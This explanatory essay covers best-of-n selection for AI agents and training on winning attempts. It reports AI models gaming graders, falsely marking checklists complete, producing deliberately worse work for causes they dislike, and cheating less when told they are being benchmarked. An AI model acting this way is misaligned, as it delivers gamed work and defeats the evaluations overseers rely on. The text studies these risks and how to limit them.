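In the example with a mean of 50, the user could see the score that mattered. On most agent benchmarks, hidden tests decide whether an attempt succeeded, and the selector has to choose without them. Researchers therefore report both the best available result, which counts a task as solved if any attempt solved it, and the selected result, which counts only the attempt the selector picked.

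*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare records of finished runs in pairs. *FunDM* (2026) had a language model read each run and estimate the chance that its code would pass the hidden tests. The table compares these results with those of Sunkaraneni and colleagues and those that Nguyen and colleagues got with unshortened text. The last column gives the selector's improvement over a single attempt as a share of the improvement from perfect selection.

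| Source | Tasks and attempts | Single attempt | Best available | Selected | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 8 attempts by GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 78% |
| *FunDM* | 100 coding tasks, about 8 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54.9% | 100% | 74% | 42% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 3 attempts by Kimi K2.6 | 59.2% | 70.8% | 64.0% | 41% |
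| Kwok and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 5 attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 1 attempt by each of 3 models | 76.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 25% |

All five selectors beat a single attempt, but four missed more than half of the possible gain. The rows can't be used to rank the selectors, because the models, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. The *FunDM* row shows 100 percent because that test included only tasks with at least one passing and one failing run.

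The success rate of the best available attempt can be misleading when outcomes depend on luck after the choice. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) studied robot-control models with sixteen candidate actions at each decision. Trying each candidate once and counting the best outcome made success seem to rise by 10.2 points. Choosing a candidate based on three trials and testing it on a new one gave a gain of 0.9 points. This is less of a problem for code, because a finished program usually gives the same result each time on the same tests.

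Selection is difficult partly because failed work can look almost the same as good work. In one of Kwok and colleagues' examples, two runs each sped up a slow database query. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that both versions gave the same output. The failed run never made that comparison on the real database. A language model grading both from 1 to 5 gave them the same grade in 88 of 100 repetitions. Kwok and colleagues then used a 20-step scale and averaged the grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. With this method, the successful run scored higher in 77 repetitions and lower in 23.

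Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector called a language model several times to accept or reject each repair, then made further calls to compare the surviving repairs in pairs. Of the problems the system still failed to solve, 89 percent had no correct repair among the eight attempts, so a better selector could not have solved them.

Another experiment used a fixed set of finished attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B and varied only what the selector could read. When the selector could also read the code repository, the share of problems solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent.

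More attempts do not always lead to a better selection. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one attempt to four raised the best available result by about half on average. The selection methods consistently fell short of that best result, and some did worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5, used as a stronger outside judge, was generally less accurate at judging the models' runs than the models themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily assess its own way of working. The comparison is imperfect because they measured self-judgment by how often a model recognised its correct runs, not by how often it would deliver one.

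Some selectors also use the other attempts as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' selector uses the number of lines of code an attempt shares with the others, which they found to be a strong sign of success. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a grader that evaluates all the solutions to a mathematics problem together. With 64 solutions per problem, it improved accuracy by up to 6 percent over strong graders that did not use the other solutions. Agreement is useful evidence when mistakes vary more than correct answers do, but if nine of ten runs make the same mistake, such as reading pounds as kilograms, agreement favours the wrong fees.

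## How selection alone can deliver gamed work

Carl stored the forty fees because he wanted the prize and had little time. A sampled run can produce the same program without any such decision, and the company will install it if the tests rank it first. How often that happens depends on how common such runs are and how many runs the company samples.

### One gamed attempt in a hundred

Suppose 1 percent of an agent's attempts at the shipping task are gamed, and a gamed attempt always scores higher than one that isn't. The company then delivers gamed work whenever at least one of its n attempts is gamed. The chance that none of them is gamed is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of delivering gamed work is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

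| Attempts | Gamed share of all attempts | Chance that the delivered repair is gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |

The middle column stays the same because every run is a draw from the same policy. At n = 100, a customer who saw only the delivered repairs would find nearly two in three gamed, and might conclude that the agent cheats to win. The company can look at all hundred attempts and would find, on average, one gamed program among them.

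The result depends heavily on the assumption that gamed attempts always rank first. Suppose instead that 30 percent of attempts are sound repairs that also pass all forty tests, and that the company picks at random among the top scorers. Gamed programs then make up one in 31 of the top scorers, and the chance of delivering one levels off at 3.2 percent as the company draws more attempts. But the shop breaks ties by speed, which probably favours the stored fees. If so, the figures in the table apply again.

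This assumes that the company chooses among finished runs. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that selects during the run instead. At each step, one model proposes four or eight possible actions and a second model picks the one to carry out. That action and its result become part of the agent's input for the next step, so the selector influences every later step. On command-line tasks, this raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percent and made the agents less likely to repeat failed commands. If such a selector favoured a shortcut, the share of gamed runs could itself rise, even though both models' weights stayed fixed.

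### The winner's curse

Selection can also mislead when no attempt exploits a flaw, because scores contain errors. The typical winner ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the grader overrates it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. If bidders estimate what an item is worth and the highest bid wins, the winner has probably overestimated its value and pays too much.

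*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the overestimate. If the scores have standard deviation σ, and a share h of their variance reflects real differences in quality, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

(1 − h) × σ × aₙ,

where aₙ is the same expected maximum as before.

The earlier agent's scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If half of the variance is error, the best of ten attempts scores 65.4 on average, but its true quality averages only 57.7. The best of 100 scores 75.1, with a true quality of 62.5. The overestimate grows from 7.7 to 12.5 points, but true quality also rises, so more attempts still help when the error is random in this way.

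A fresh, independent measurement would correct random error, but not an error that the grader makes every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the data come from a randomised trial, a model predicts them accurately, and a separate part of them is kept for evaluation. The option the model ranks highest still achieves nothing, because choosing it leads to exactly the region where the model's predictions fail. Similarly, running the forty tests again on Carl's program would only produce another perfect score.

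### The hacking threshold

More selection does harm when quality declines among the highest-scoring attempts. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study selection methods with an adjustable strength, such as the n in best-of-n sampling. Greater strength raises the expected score and moves the output further from the policy. They define the hacking threshold as the strength beyond which expected true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

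The 1 percent example has such a threshold. Suppose the scores of ordinary attempts equal their true quality, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a gamed repair is worth nothing. The expected quality of the delivered repair is then

0.99ⁿ × (50 + 10 × aₙ).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding gamed work, and the second is the expected quality of the best ordinary attempt. Up to eight attempts, the benefit of having more to choose from outweighs the growing risk of selecting gamed work, and the expected quality of the selected attempt rises from 49.5 to 59.3. It then falls to 27.5 at 100 attempts and to almost zero at 1,000. If only one attempt in a thousand were gamed, expected quality would peak at roughly 50 attempts.

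Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it states only that expected true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem requires that stronger selection favour higher scores over lower ones across the whole range. Best-of-n sampling meets this condition because going from 10 draws to 100 multiplies the density at score percentile u by 10 × u⁹⁰, which increases with u. The proportional change in density from a slight increase in selection strength must also grow with the score, as it does in best-of-n sampling. Finally, true quality must have an upper and a lower limit, as human ratings do.

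These conditions are not quite enough to guarantee the theorem's conclusion. Suppose the lower-scoring half of all attempts has quality 0.5 and those between the 50th and 99th percentiles have quality 1. The top one in 10,000 are excellent repairs with quality 1, and the rest of the top 1% are gamed and have quality 0. Expected quality rises from 0.74 with one attempt to 0.94 with five, drops to 0.06 with 500 and recovers to over 0.99 with 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

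That restriction leaves four possible shapes. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish them by how quality changes with the score at each end of its range.

| Shape | Quality among the lowest scores | Quality among the highest scores | Expected quality as selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Rises, then falls |
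| Reward grokking | Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Falls from the start |

With many attempts, the quality of the selected one depends on how good the highest-scoring attempts are. With few, the whole range of scores matters, since drawing two attempts instead of one helps only if higher-scoring attempts tend to be better. If quality peaks at a low score, adding a second attempt already makes the expected result worse, so the user sees only a decline.

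Reward hacking can occur without a rare, worthless attempt. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' constructed examples, quality increases smoothly up to the 92nd percentile of scores and then falls to zero at the very top. Under their formula, expected quality on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.19 with one attempt, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and drops to 0.27 with 100.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the same four shapes by comparing the best-scoring right answer with the best-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, extra attempts first help and then hurt when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Write m for the difference between the two averages and s for the difference between the two standard deviations.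 The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n = exp(m² / (2 × s²)).

Suppose right answers average 60 with a standard deviation of 6, and wrong answers average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The crossover then comes at about 23 attempts. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 8, it would come at about 270,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore make a nearby threshold look out of reach. Yano and colleagues present the formula as a rough scale, and the best number of attempts may differ from its result.

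### When selection has nothing to find

Selection cannot deliver gamed work if the policy never produces any. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which this was nearly the case. It asked models to confirm that everything on the checklist for an expensive training run was done. Some items, assigned to the model itself, had not been done, but the grader rewarded only attempts that presented the list as complete. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini produced no gamed attempts in 10,240 independent draws.

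This does not prove that the probability is zero. If it were 0.03 percent, 10,240 draws would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing no gamed attempt. Taking 0.03 percent as a reasonable upper limit, best-of-100 sampling would deliver gamed work at most about 3 percent of the time. For best-of-1,000, that maximum rises to 26 percent, so the null result is reassuring only for a moderate number of samples.

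Two other models did produce gamed attempts on this task, gpt-4o in 0.2 percent of 1,024 draws and o1-mini in 1.1 percent of 256 draws. At those rates, best-of-100 sampling would deliver gamed work about 18 percent of the time with gpt-4o and 67 percent with o1-mini, though each rate rests on only two or three gamed attempts. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the experiment illustrates the limit but is weak evidence of how often current agents game a task.

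The small model could produce the gamed answer. McKee-Reid and colleagues, who also trained it on such answers, showed the model its low reward and asked it to reflect before trying again. About 2 percent of these sequences ended in a gamed attempt. Each retry had a new input, so the retries were not further draws from the original distribution.

### When the tests share the solver's mistake

Selection can also favor bad work that is not gamed. Suppose the shop's task description wrongly states that no order ships from more than two warehouses. An agent that believes this may write programs that ignore a third warehouse. If a model writes the tests from the same description, the tests will probably omit it too, and the faulty programs will pass.

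He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Verification Trap*. They added a false statement to programming tasks, for example that an input list is always sorted, and left the required function and the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and the tests used to choose among them came from the same altered description.

Across eleven combinations of model and benchmark, the false statement lowered the share of tasks with a correct selected program by 8.4 percentage points. About half of the loss arose before selection, because fewer sets of 64 programs contained a correct one. The other 4.3 points came from cases where the selector chose a wrong program even though a correct one was available.

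The false statement made the tests weaker. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of list inputs in the tests that were unsorted, and so could expose the mistake, fell from 41 to 22 percent on one benchmark. With a true but irrelevant statement instead, the share was 42 percent. When He et al. kept a set of finished programs fixed and removed the false statement only from the test-writer's instructions, the rate of such wrong choices fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on the test-writer.

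Writing more tests helped little. For a smaller model, going from 5 tests to 30 left the rate of wrong choices unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by 2.6 points on another, because the added tests came from the same misinformed source. A separate reviewer, instructed to check the programs' robustness without relying on the false statement, raised the share of correct selections from 77.0 to 81.8 percent, and further reviewing brought it to 82.4 percent. In the same comparison, extra tests raised it to only 78.0 percent.

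More attempts do not make up for a weak grader. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) built artificial graders that reject 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent of wrong programs. On difficult programming problems, drawing more attempts helped mainly when the grader could reject wrong ones. In their alternative method, the model writes related practice problems and trains on them, which requires no grader for the original problem. With no usable grader, this method raised the share of correct programs by 35 points, but it gained almost nothing on problems the model had originally solved in at most a tenth of its attempts. The method goes beyond selection because it changes the model's weights.

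### Limiting the damage

If true quality peaks at some n, the simplest remedy is to stop at that n. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune estimates this n from a sample of attempts that have both a grader score and a rating of true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles, estimates how expected quality would change with a slightly larger n, and finds the n at which the change is zero.

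HedgeTune found the correct peak in the smooth example above. In a separate experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores they treated as true quality. They found a good n for these models by trying different values and comparing the results. When a small model's scores consistently fell as true quality rose, the best policy was not to select at all.

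The ratings only need to be collected once, but the rated sample has to include gamed attempts. If 1 percent of attempts are gamed, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. With such a sample, more selection would always appear better in the shipping example.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no ratings. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stops early if the wrong answers seem likely to overtake them. The weak point is the assumption that the higher curve represents the right answers, because a cluster of gamed attempts with top scores would be treated as right answers too.

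Softer selection keeps n fixed but does not always deliver the top-scoring attempt. In soft best-of-n sampling, the probability of delivering an attempt with score r is proportional to exp(λ × r), where λ sets how strongly the score counts. Suppose one gamed attempt scores 1.0 and nine ordinary ones score 0.6. Best-of-ten sampling always delivers the gamed attempt. Soft selection delivers it 45 percent of the time with λ = 5 and 10 percent of the time with λ = 0, which makes the choice random. Soft selection is also more likely than best-of-ten to pass over an excellent attempt.

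Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit on 60,000 machine-written summaries of one Reddit post, after reversing the relation between score and quality for the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more attempts, soft selection with the best λ gave roughly 10 percent higher expected quality than ordinary best-of-n sampling. Here too, finding the best λ requires ratings of true quality.

The gains were less clear in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models. With 75 candidates, no single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of grader error. The study calls the method a modest mitigation.

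Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores that are least likely to be reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. In one example, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 to a word problem was long, wrong and not in the required format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place.

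Yu and colleagues tested the method with a small Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the accuracy at the best number of attempts, then the accuracy at 512 attempts.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
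| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. On the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests its scores were a poor guide there.

Training the second network requires only the model's own answers to a set of problems, with no ratings of true quality. Choosing the size of the penalty, however, requires some known correct answers to compare accuracy across settings. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 attempts ranged from 72.5 percent with a light penalty to 81.0 percent with a heavier one.

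The method also relies on unfamiliar answers being the suspicious ones. This works in the 1 percent example, where stored fees are rare, although an unusually good repair might also lose points. If half of the agent's ordinary attempts stored the fees, the second network would learn to reproduce them accurately, so those attempts would receive little or no penalty.

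## Whether attempts react to a prize described in the prompt

The web shop could add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that ten attempts are under way and that the best one earns 1,000 dollars. We would need experiments to find out whether this changes the attempts.

By early 2024, some ChatGPT users were promising tips or making threats in their prompts and arguing about whether anyone could measure the effect. Three studies from 2026 examine such promises more systematically.

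### Measuring a model's effort

An economist can measure Anna's effort by what she gives up, such as three evenings. This measure doesn't work for a language model, which has no free time to give up, so researchers look instead for signs that usually accompany effort in people.

The easiest sign of effort to measure is the length of the output. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so a longer answer takes more work, though the extra text may be padding. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The length of that reasoning is closer to time spent thinking, but a model can also repeat itself without making progress.

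Users care about the quality of an attempt, but quality depends on ability as well as effort. It cannot improve on tasks the model already gets right every time, and it may not improve on tasks that are far too hard for the model. When another model judges quality, a higher score may also reflect that model's bias toward longer text.

An agent has other ways to work harder, such as reading more files or running the tests again before it stops. The three studies tested single answers rather than long agent runs, so they don't show whether a promised prize affects this kind of persistence.

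### A competition for an outcome the model prefers

Money may be a poor prize for a language model, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026) began *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by finding out which outcomes each model prefers. They asked seven models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or enacting different policies, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top of its animal list and saving one cockroach near the bottom. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

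Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese for a competition described in the prompt. According to the prompt, judges would compare pieces on the same topic, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece came first. Each model received two versions of the prompt, identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other named one from the bottom third.

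Three other models compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcome, and they could declare a tie. They read each pair in both orders because a judge may favour whichever piece comes first.

If preferred outcomes worked as incentives, the pieces written for them should have won clearly more than half of the decided comparisons. They won 51.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie. Zhou and Ackerman also found no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

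The same models did write better when the prompt urged them to. Both versions of the prompt promised funding for a healthcare project at a children's hospital, but one ended with an appeal stressing the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. Responses to the version with the appeal won 76.8 percent of decided comparisons and were clearly better in 25 of the 28 combinations.

Two further tests changed other parts of the prompt. One compared prompts that called the model "world-class" at the task with prompts that called it "skilled". The other compared a competition with a stated harmful outcome for winning with a competition that had no stated outcome. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the first version named in each row.

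| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

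The formula n/(n + 1) gives the best of three attempts a 75 percent chance of beating a fresh single attempt. By this measure, the appeal for effort did about as much as drawing three attempts and letting the judges pick one, and it added only a few lines to the prompt. The comparison is rough because the 76.8 percent leaves out ties.

### Why preferred outcomes made no difference

The appeal for effort improved on a prompt that did no worse than the prompts with preferred outcomes, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. Larger gaps in a model's ranking of the two outcomes in a pair did not produce larger differences in quality, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did no better than a competition with nothing at stake. This is evidence against the explanation that the paired outcomes were too similar in value. Zhou and Ackerman also repeated the essay task with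 reasoning switched on, to give the models time to consider the prize, and again found no effect.

The results for harmful outcomes show that the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to resist, and they excluded refusals from the comparison. The remaining pieces were still worse than those written with no outcome at stake, which resembles sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work. This counts as a response to an incentive under the test of changing the prize and comparing the distributions. A described prize can therefore affect these models' work, although a model's ranking of ordinary outcomes is a poor guide to whether it will.

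A model may also doubt that the sponsor exists. A person told that a good essay would save 1,000 lives would probably doubt it too, and might write the same essay with or without the offer. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that does not care about the outcome from one that does not believe the offer.

The appeal for effort lengthened incident reports by an average of 66 words and essays by 17. Preferred outcomes lengthened the essays by 0.3 words. A separate model, which did not know which texts were written with the appeal, found the follow-up actions proposed in those incident reports more concrete and the arguments in those essays deeper. The judges tended to prefer the longer piece, so length may explain part of the 76.8 percent.

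Every version of the prompt described a competition, so the study cannot show whether competition itself has an effect, or whether a model would react to more rivals. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

### Fifty cents per correct answer

Economists often study how people respond to pay by giving them dull tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and offered the models money. They ran each model 20 times on each task.

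Their prompts varied two things. Half promised 50 cents for each correct answer, and the others said there was no payment. Half also told the model it was a human participant in an academic experiment, in case a model playing a person would respond to pay as people do. The table gives the average accuracy in each of the four conditions.

| | No payment | 50 cents per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
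| Ordinary prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Prompt that assigns a human role | 68.6% | 68.6% |

A fifth prompt, which mentioned neither money nor a human role, gave 68.5 percent. Each figure rests on 3,680 answers, so an overall change of three points would probably have shown up. Each model gave only 20 answers per task in each condition, too few to tell a modest effect from chance.

A language model can put in more effort by producing more tokens, since each token takes computation. The models whose incident reports grew by 66 words used more computation than they did for the shorter reports, so they had room to adjust their effort. Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models "have no effort margin to adjust" because the text of the prompt does not alter the underlying computation, but this reasoning applies only to the computation for each token.

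The design also left little room for extra effort to improve accuracy. Under the neutral prompt, the models got every addition right and scored at least 90 percent on three of the other tasks. Models with an adjustable reasoning setting were already on "high". An answer longer than 2,048 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), including the reasoning, counted as wrong, so a model that thought longer because of the money could have lost points. The study is therefore good evidence that promising 50 cents does not make models more accurate on short puzzles, but weaker evidence about whether they work longer, since Belotti and colleagues compared the conditions only by accuracy.

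Fifty cents per answer is also piece-rate pay, and no model could lose it to a rival.

Belotti and colleagues suggest that researchers who run experiments online could use this result to help detect participants who hand the work to a chatbot. The researchers could offer similar tasks with and without pay, because a person may work harder for money while the chatbot's accuracy stays the same.

### Promised gains and threatened losses

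*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of encouragement, along with some discouragement, by placing one of ten short texts before each of 1,305 tasks. The tasks ranged from explaining code to counting from one to a billion. One text promised a 1,000-dollar reward for success, another threatened a loss of money, and others used punishment, guilt or the purpose of the work. Two discouraging texts described the task as meaningless or too hard to be worth trying.

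Nahum and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. They asked each model to rate its motivation on a scale up to 100, had a judge model rate the effort visible in each answer from 1 to 7, and counted the tokens in each answer. In a separate experiment, the models chose which of two tasks to do.

All the encouraging texts raised the models' stated motivation. Promising money for a task also made models more likely to choose it, but improved their work less reliably. Effort ratings rose or answers got slightly better for some combinations of model and text, but not for others. Discouragement had more consistent effects. Models avoided a task described as futile, and when they had to do it, their answers were shorter and worse.

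Stated motivation is therefore a poor measure of effort. A prompt that mentions 1,000 dollars can raise a model's rating of its own motivation without improving its work. Stated motivation did correlate with better answers across tasks (0.33 to 0.41), but some of this may reflect the tasks themselves. For example, a model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion would do that task badly at any level of motivation.

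For every model except Llama 3.1, the threat of losing money raised stated motivation, rated effort and performance more than the promise of earning it. The threat also lengthened answers. People similarly give more weight to losing a sum than to gaining the same sum, a tendency called loss aversion.

The resemblance does not show that the models dislike losing money. They learned from human writing, in which threats often come before careful work, so they may treat a threat as a stronger instruction to take the task seriously. Each framing also had only one wording, so the difference may come from the particular words. Testing several wordings of each framing would help separate these explanations.

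In both this study and that of Zhou and Ackerman, outcomes affected the models' choices more reliably than they affected the quality of the models' work. This matters for the comparison with contests because a larger prize can attract entrants as well as make them work harder. A sampled run involves no decision about entry, since the company starts it and assigns the task. Even if a prize would make a model choose the shipping task over another, the company gains nothing from that preference when it offers only one task.

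### Ten runs that read the same sentence

Suppose the shop's sentence about 1,000 dollars did raise the agent's mean score from 50 to 55 without changing the spread. The expected best of ten would rise from 65.4 to 70.4. All ten runs would have the same higher mean because their prompts would all contain the same sentence, and no run would have information about the effort in the others.

The company could also write in the prompt that a hundred attempts are competing but draw only ten. Those ten would come from the same distribution as if it had drawn a hundred.

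Human contestants rarely see each other's work before the deadline, so they also act on what they believe about their rivals, and a false announcement could mislead them too. But they can look at the list of entrants, talk to each other and remember earlier contests, and adjust their effort accordingly. A sampled run has only its input and whatever its tools return, so it can react only to a description of its rivals.

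A capable model might still reason strategically, in the ordinary sense, about that description. If told in the prompt that only the best of ten repairs counts, it might conclude that a risky approach with a small chance of an excellent result is better than a safe one. Each of the ten runs would be equally likely to make this choice, without coordinating with the others. An experimenter could test for this by varying the number of attempts stated in the prompt while holding the real number fixed. Neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Belotti and colleagues did so.

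A prompt can also improve the typical attempt while making the expected best attempt worse. Suppose an appeal to be careful raises the mean score from 50 to 53 but narrows the standard deviation from 10 to 7, because the agent takes fewer chances. The expected best of ten then falls from 65.4 to 63.8. The win rates in Zhou and Ackerman's study compare single attempts, so they cannot be used to tell whether the spread changed. A user who plans to draw many attempts has to measure the spread.

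### When the prompt looks like a test

Models may also react to things the user never wrote, such as signs that the task is a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 percent of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during a test conversation, and a judge decides whether treating the situation as a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it did in 43 percent of the conversations with Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent of those with the earlier Claude Opus 5. As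 cheema points out, these figures do not measure how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. The model might have been more honest, more cautious, or more willing to treat the task as a game.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment built to tempt an agent into cheating. Some runs began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With this line, the share of Fable 5.2's attempts that cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

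These shares can go into the formula for the chance that selection delivers a gamed attempt, again assuming that gamed attempts always rank first. With Fable 5.2, best-of-ten sampling would deliver gamed work 98 percent of the time without the extra line and 52 percent with it. With its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the chance would be over 99.9 percent either way, so the line would make almost no difference. Even with Fable 5.2, drawing ten attempts undoes much of the line's benefit.

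These results come from a few days' work in one environment, and peralice calls them tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task, so its low rate with the extra line may not carry over to tasks that look less like traps.

Test awareness also complicates the experiments on prizes, because a prompt that offers a language model 1,000 dollars, or promises that a sponsor will save 60 giant pandas, looks a lot like an experiment. A model that notices this may behave differently than it would if it read the same offer in ordinary use. The studies by Zhou and Ackerman, Belotti and colleagues, and Nahum and colleagues used models older than Mythos 5.2, so their results may not hold for models that consider in nearly every run that they might be in a test.

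If a model is frozen, selecting among its attempts later cannot change them. Whether the model responds strategically to a prize described in the prompt is an empirical question, to be tested for a given model and prompt. The shop could test this by running the agent fifty times with the sentence about the prize and fifty times without it, then comparing all hundred scores instead of only the two winners. With a standard deviation of 10, that would usually be enough to detect a six-point shift in the mean. Detecting a rise in gamed attempts from 1 to 3 percent would take roughly 800 runs of each kind.

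## How training on winning attempts changes the policy

A prize described in the prompt does not change the model's weights, but the web shop could change them by training the model on its best-scoring repairs.

### Sample, filter, imitate, repeat

The simplest way to do this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Lambert calls widely used but poorly documented. It has four steps.

1. Choose a set of tasks and a grader.
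2. Draw several attempts at each task from the current policy, often 10 to 30 or more.
3. Score the attempts and keep the best ones, or all those that pass.
4. Train the model to imitate the attempts it kept.

In expert iteration, the developer then returns to step 2 with the trained model.

Training teaches the model to imitate an attempt by adjusting the weights so that each token in the attempt becomes more probable given the text before it. The score only determines which attempts are kept. If a run that stores forty fees and a run that calculates them properly both pass, the model learns equally from both.

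*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) points out that when the grader only passes or fails attempts, the kept attempts are exact samples from the original policy, conditioned on passing. The filter removes the failures and leaves the passing attempts in their original proportions, so if honest passes have probability h and gamed passes have probability g, the gamed share of the kept attempts is g / (g + h).

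Suppose an agent games 1 percent of its attempts at each of three tasks, and every gamed attempt passes.

| Task | Honest passes | Gamed passes | Gamed share of kept attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Difficult | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Too hard for the agent | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The agent games all three tasks equally often, but the training data for the hardest one consist entirely of gamed attempts. A model that learned these data perfectly would game that task every time.

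The overall effect depends on how the developer combines the tasks. If the agent attempts the easy task and the hardest task 100 times each, about 51 of the easy attempts and 1 of the hardest pass. If the developer keeps every pass, 3.8 percent of the training set is gamed. As Dai and Du note, pooling the passes weights each task by its pass rate, so the model mostly trains on tasks it can already do.

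A developer might correct for this by keeping only one passing attempt per task. With many tasks of both kinds and 100 attempts at each, about 63 percent of the hardest tasks would then contribute an attempt, and all of those attempts would be gamed. The gamed share of the training set would rise to 40 percent.

Lambert also describes keeping the highest-scoring attempts across all tasks instead of the best attempt at each. In an example with five tasks and four attempts at each, this selects two attempts from one task and none from another. Attempts at a task with easily gamed tests could therefore fill much of the training set.

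Fine-tuning on answers selected only because they passed can make a model worse. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that, in a test with a loophole in the prompt, fine-tuning on randomly chosen passing answers lowered true performance from 19.6 to 15.9 percent.
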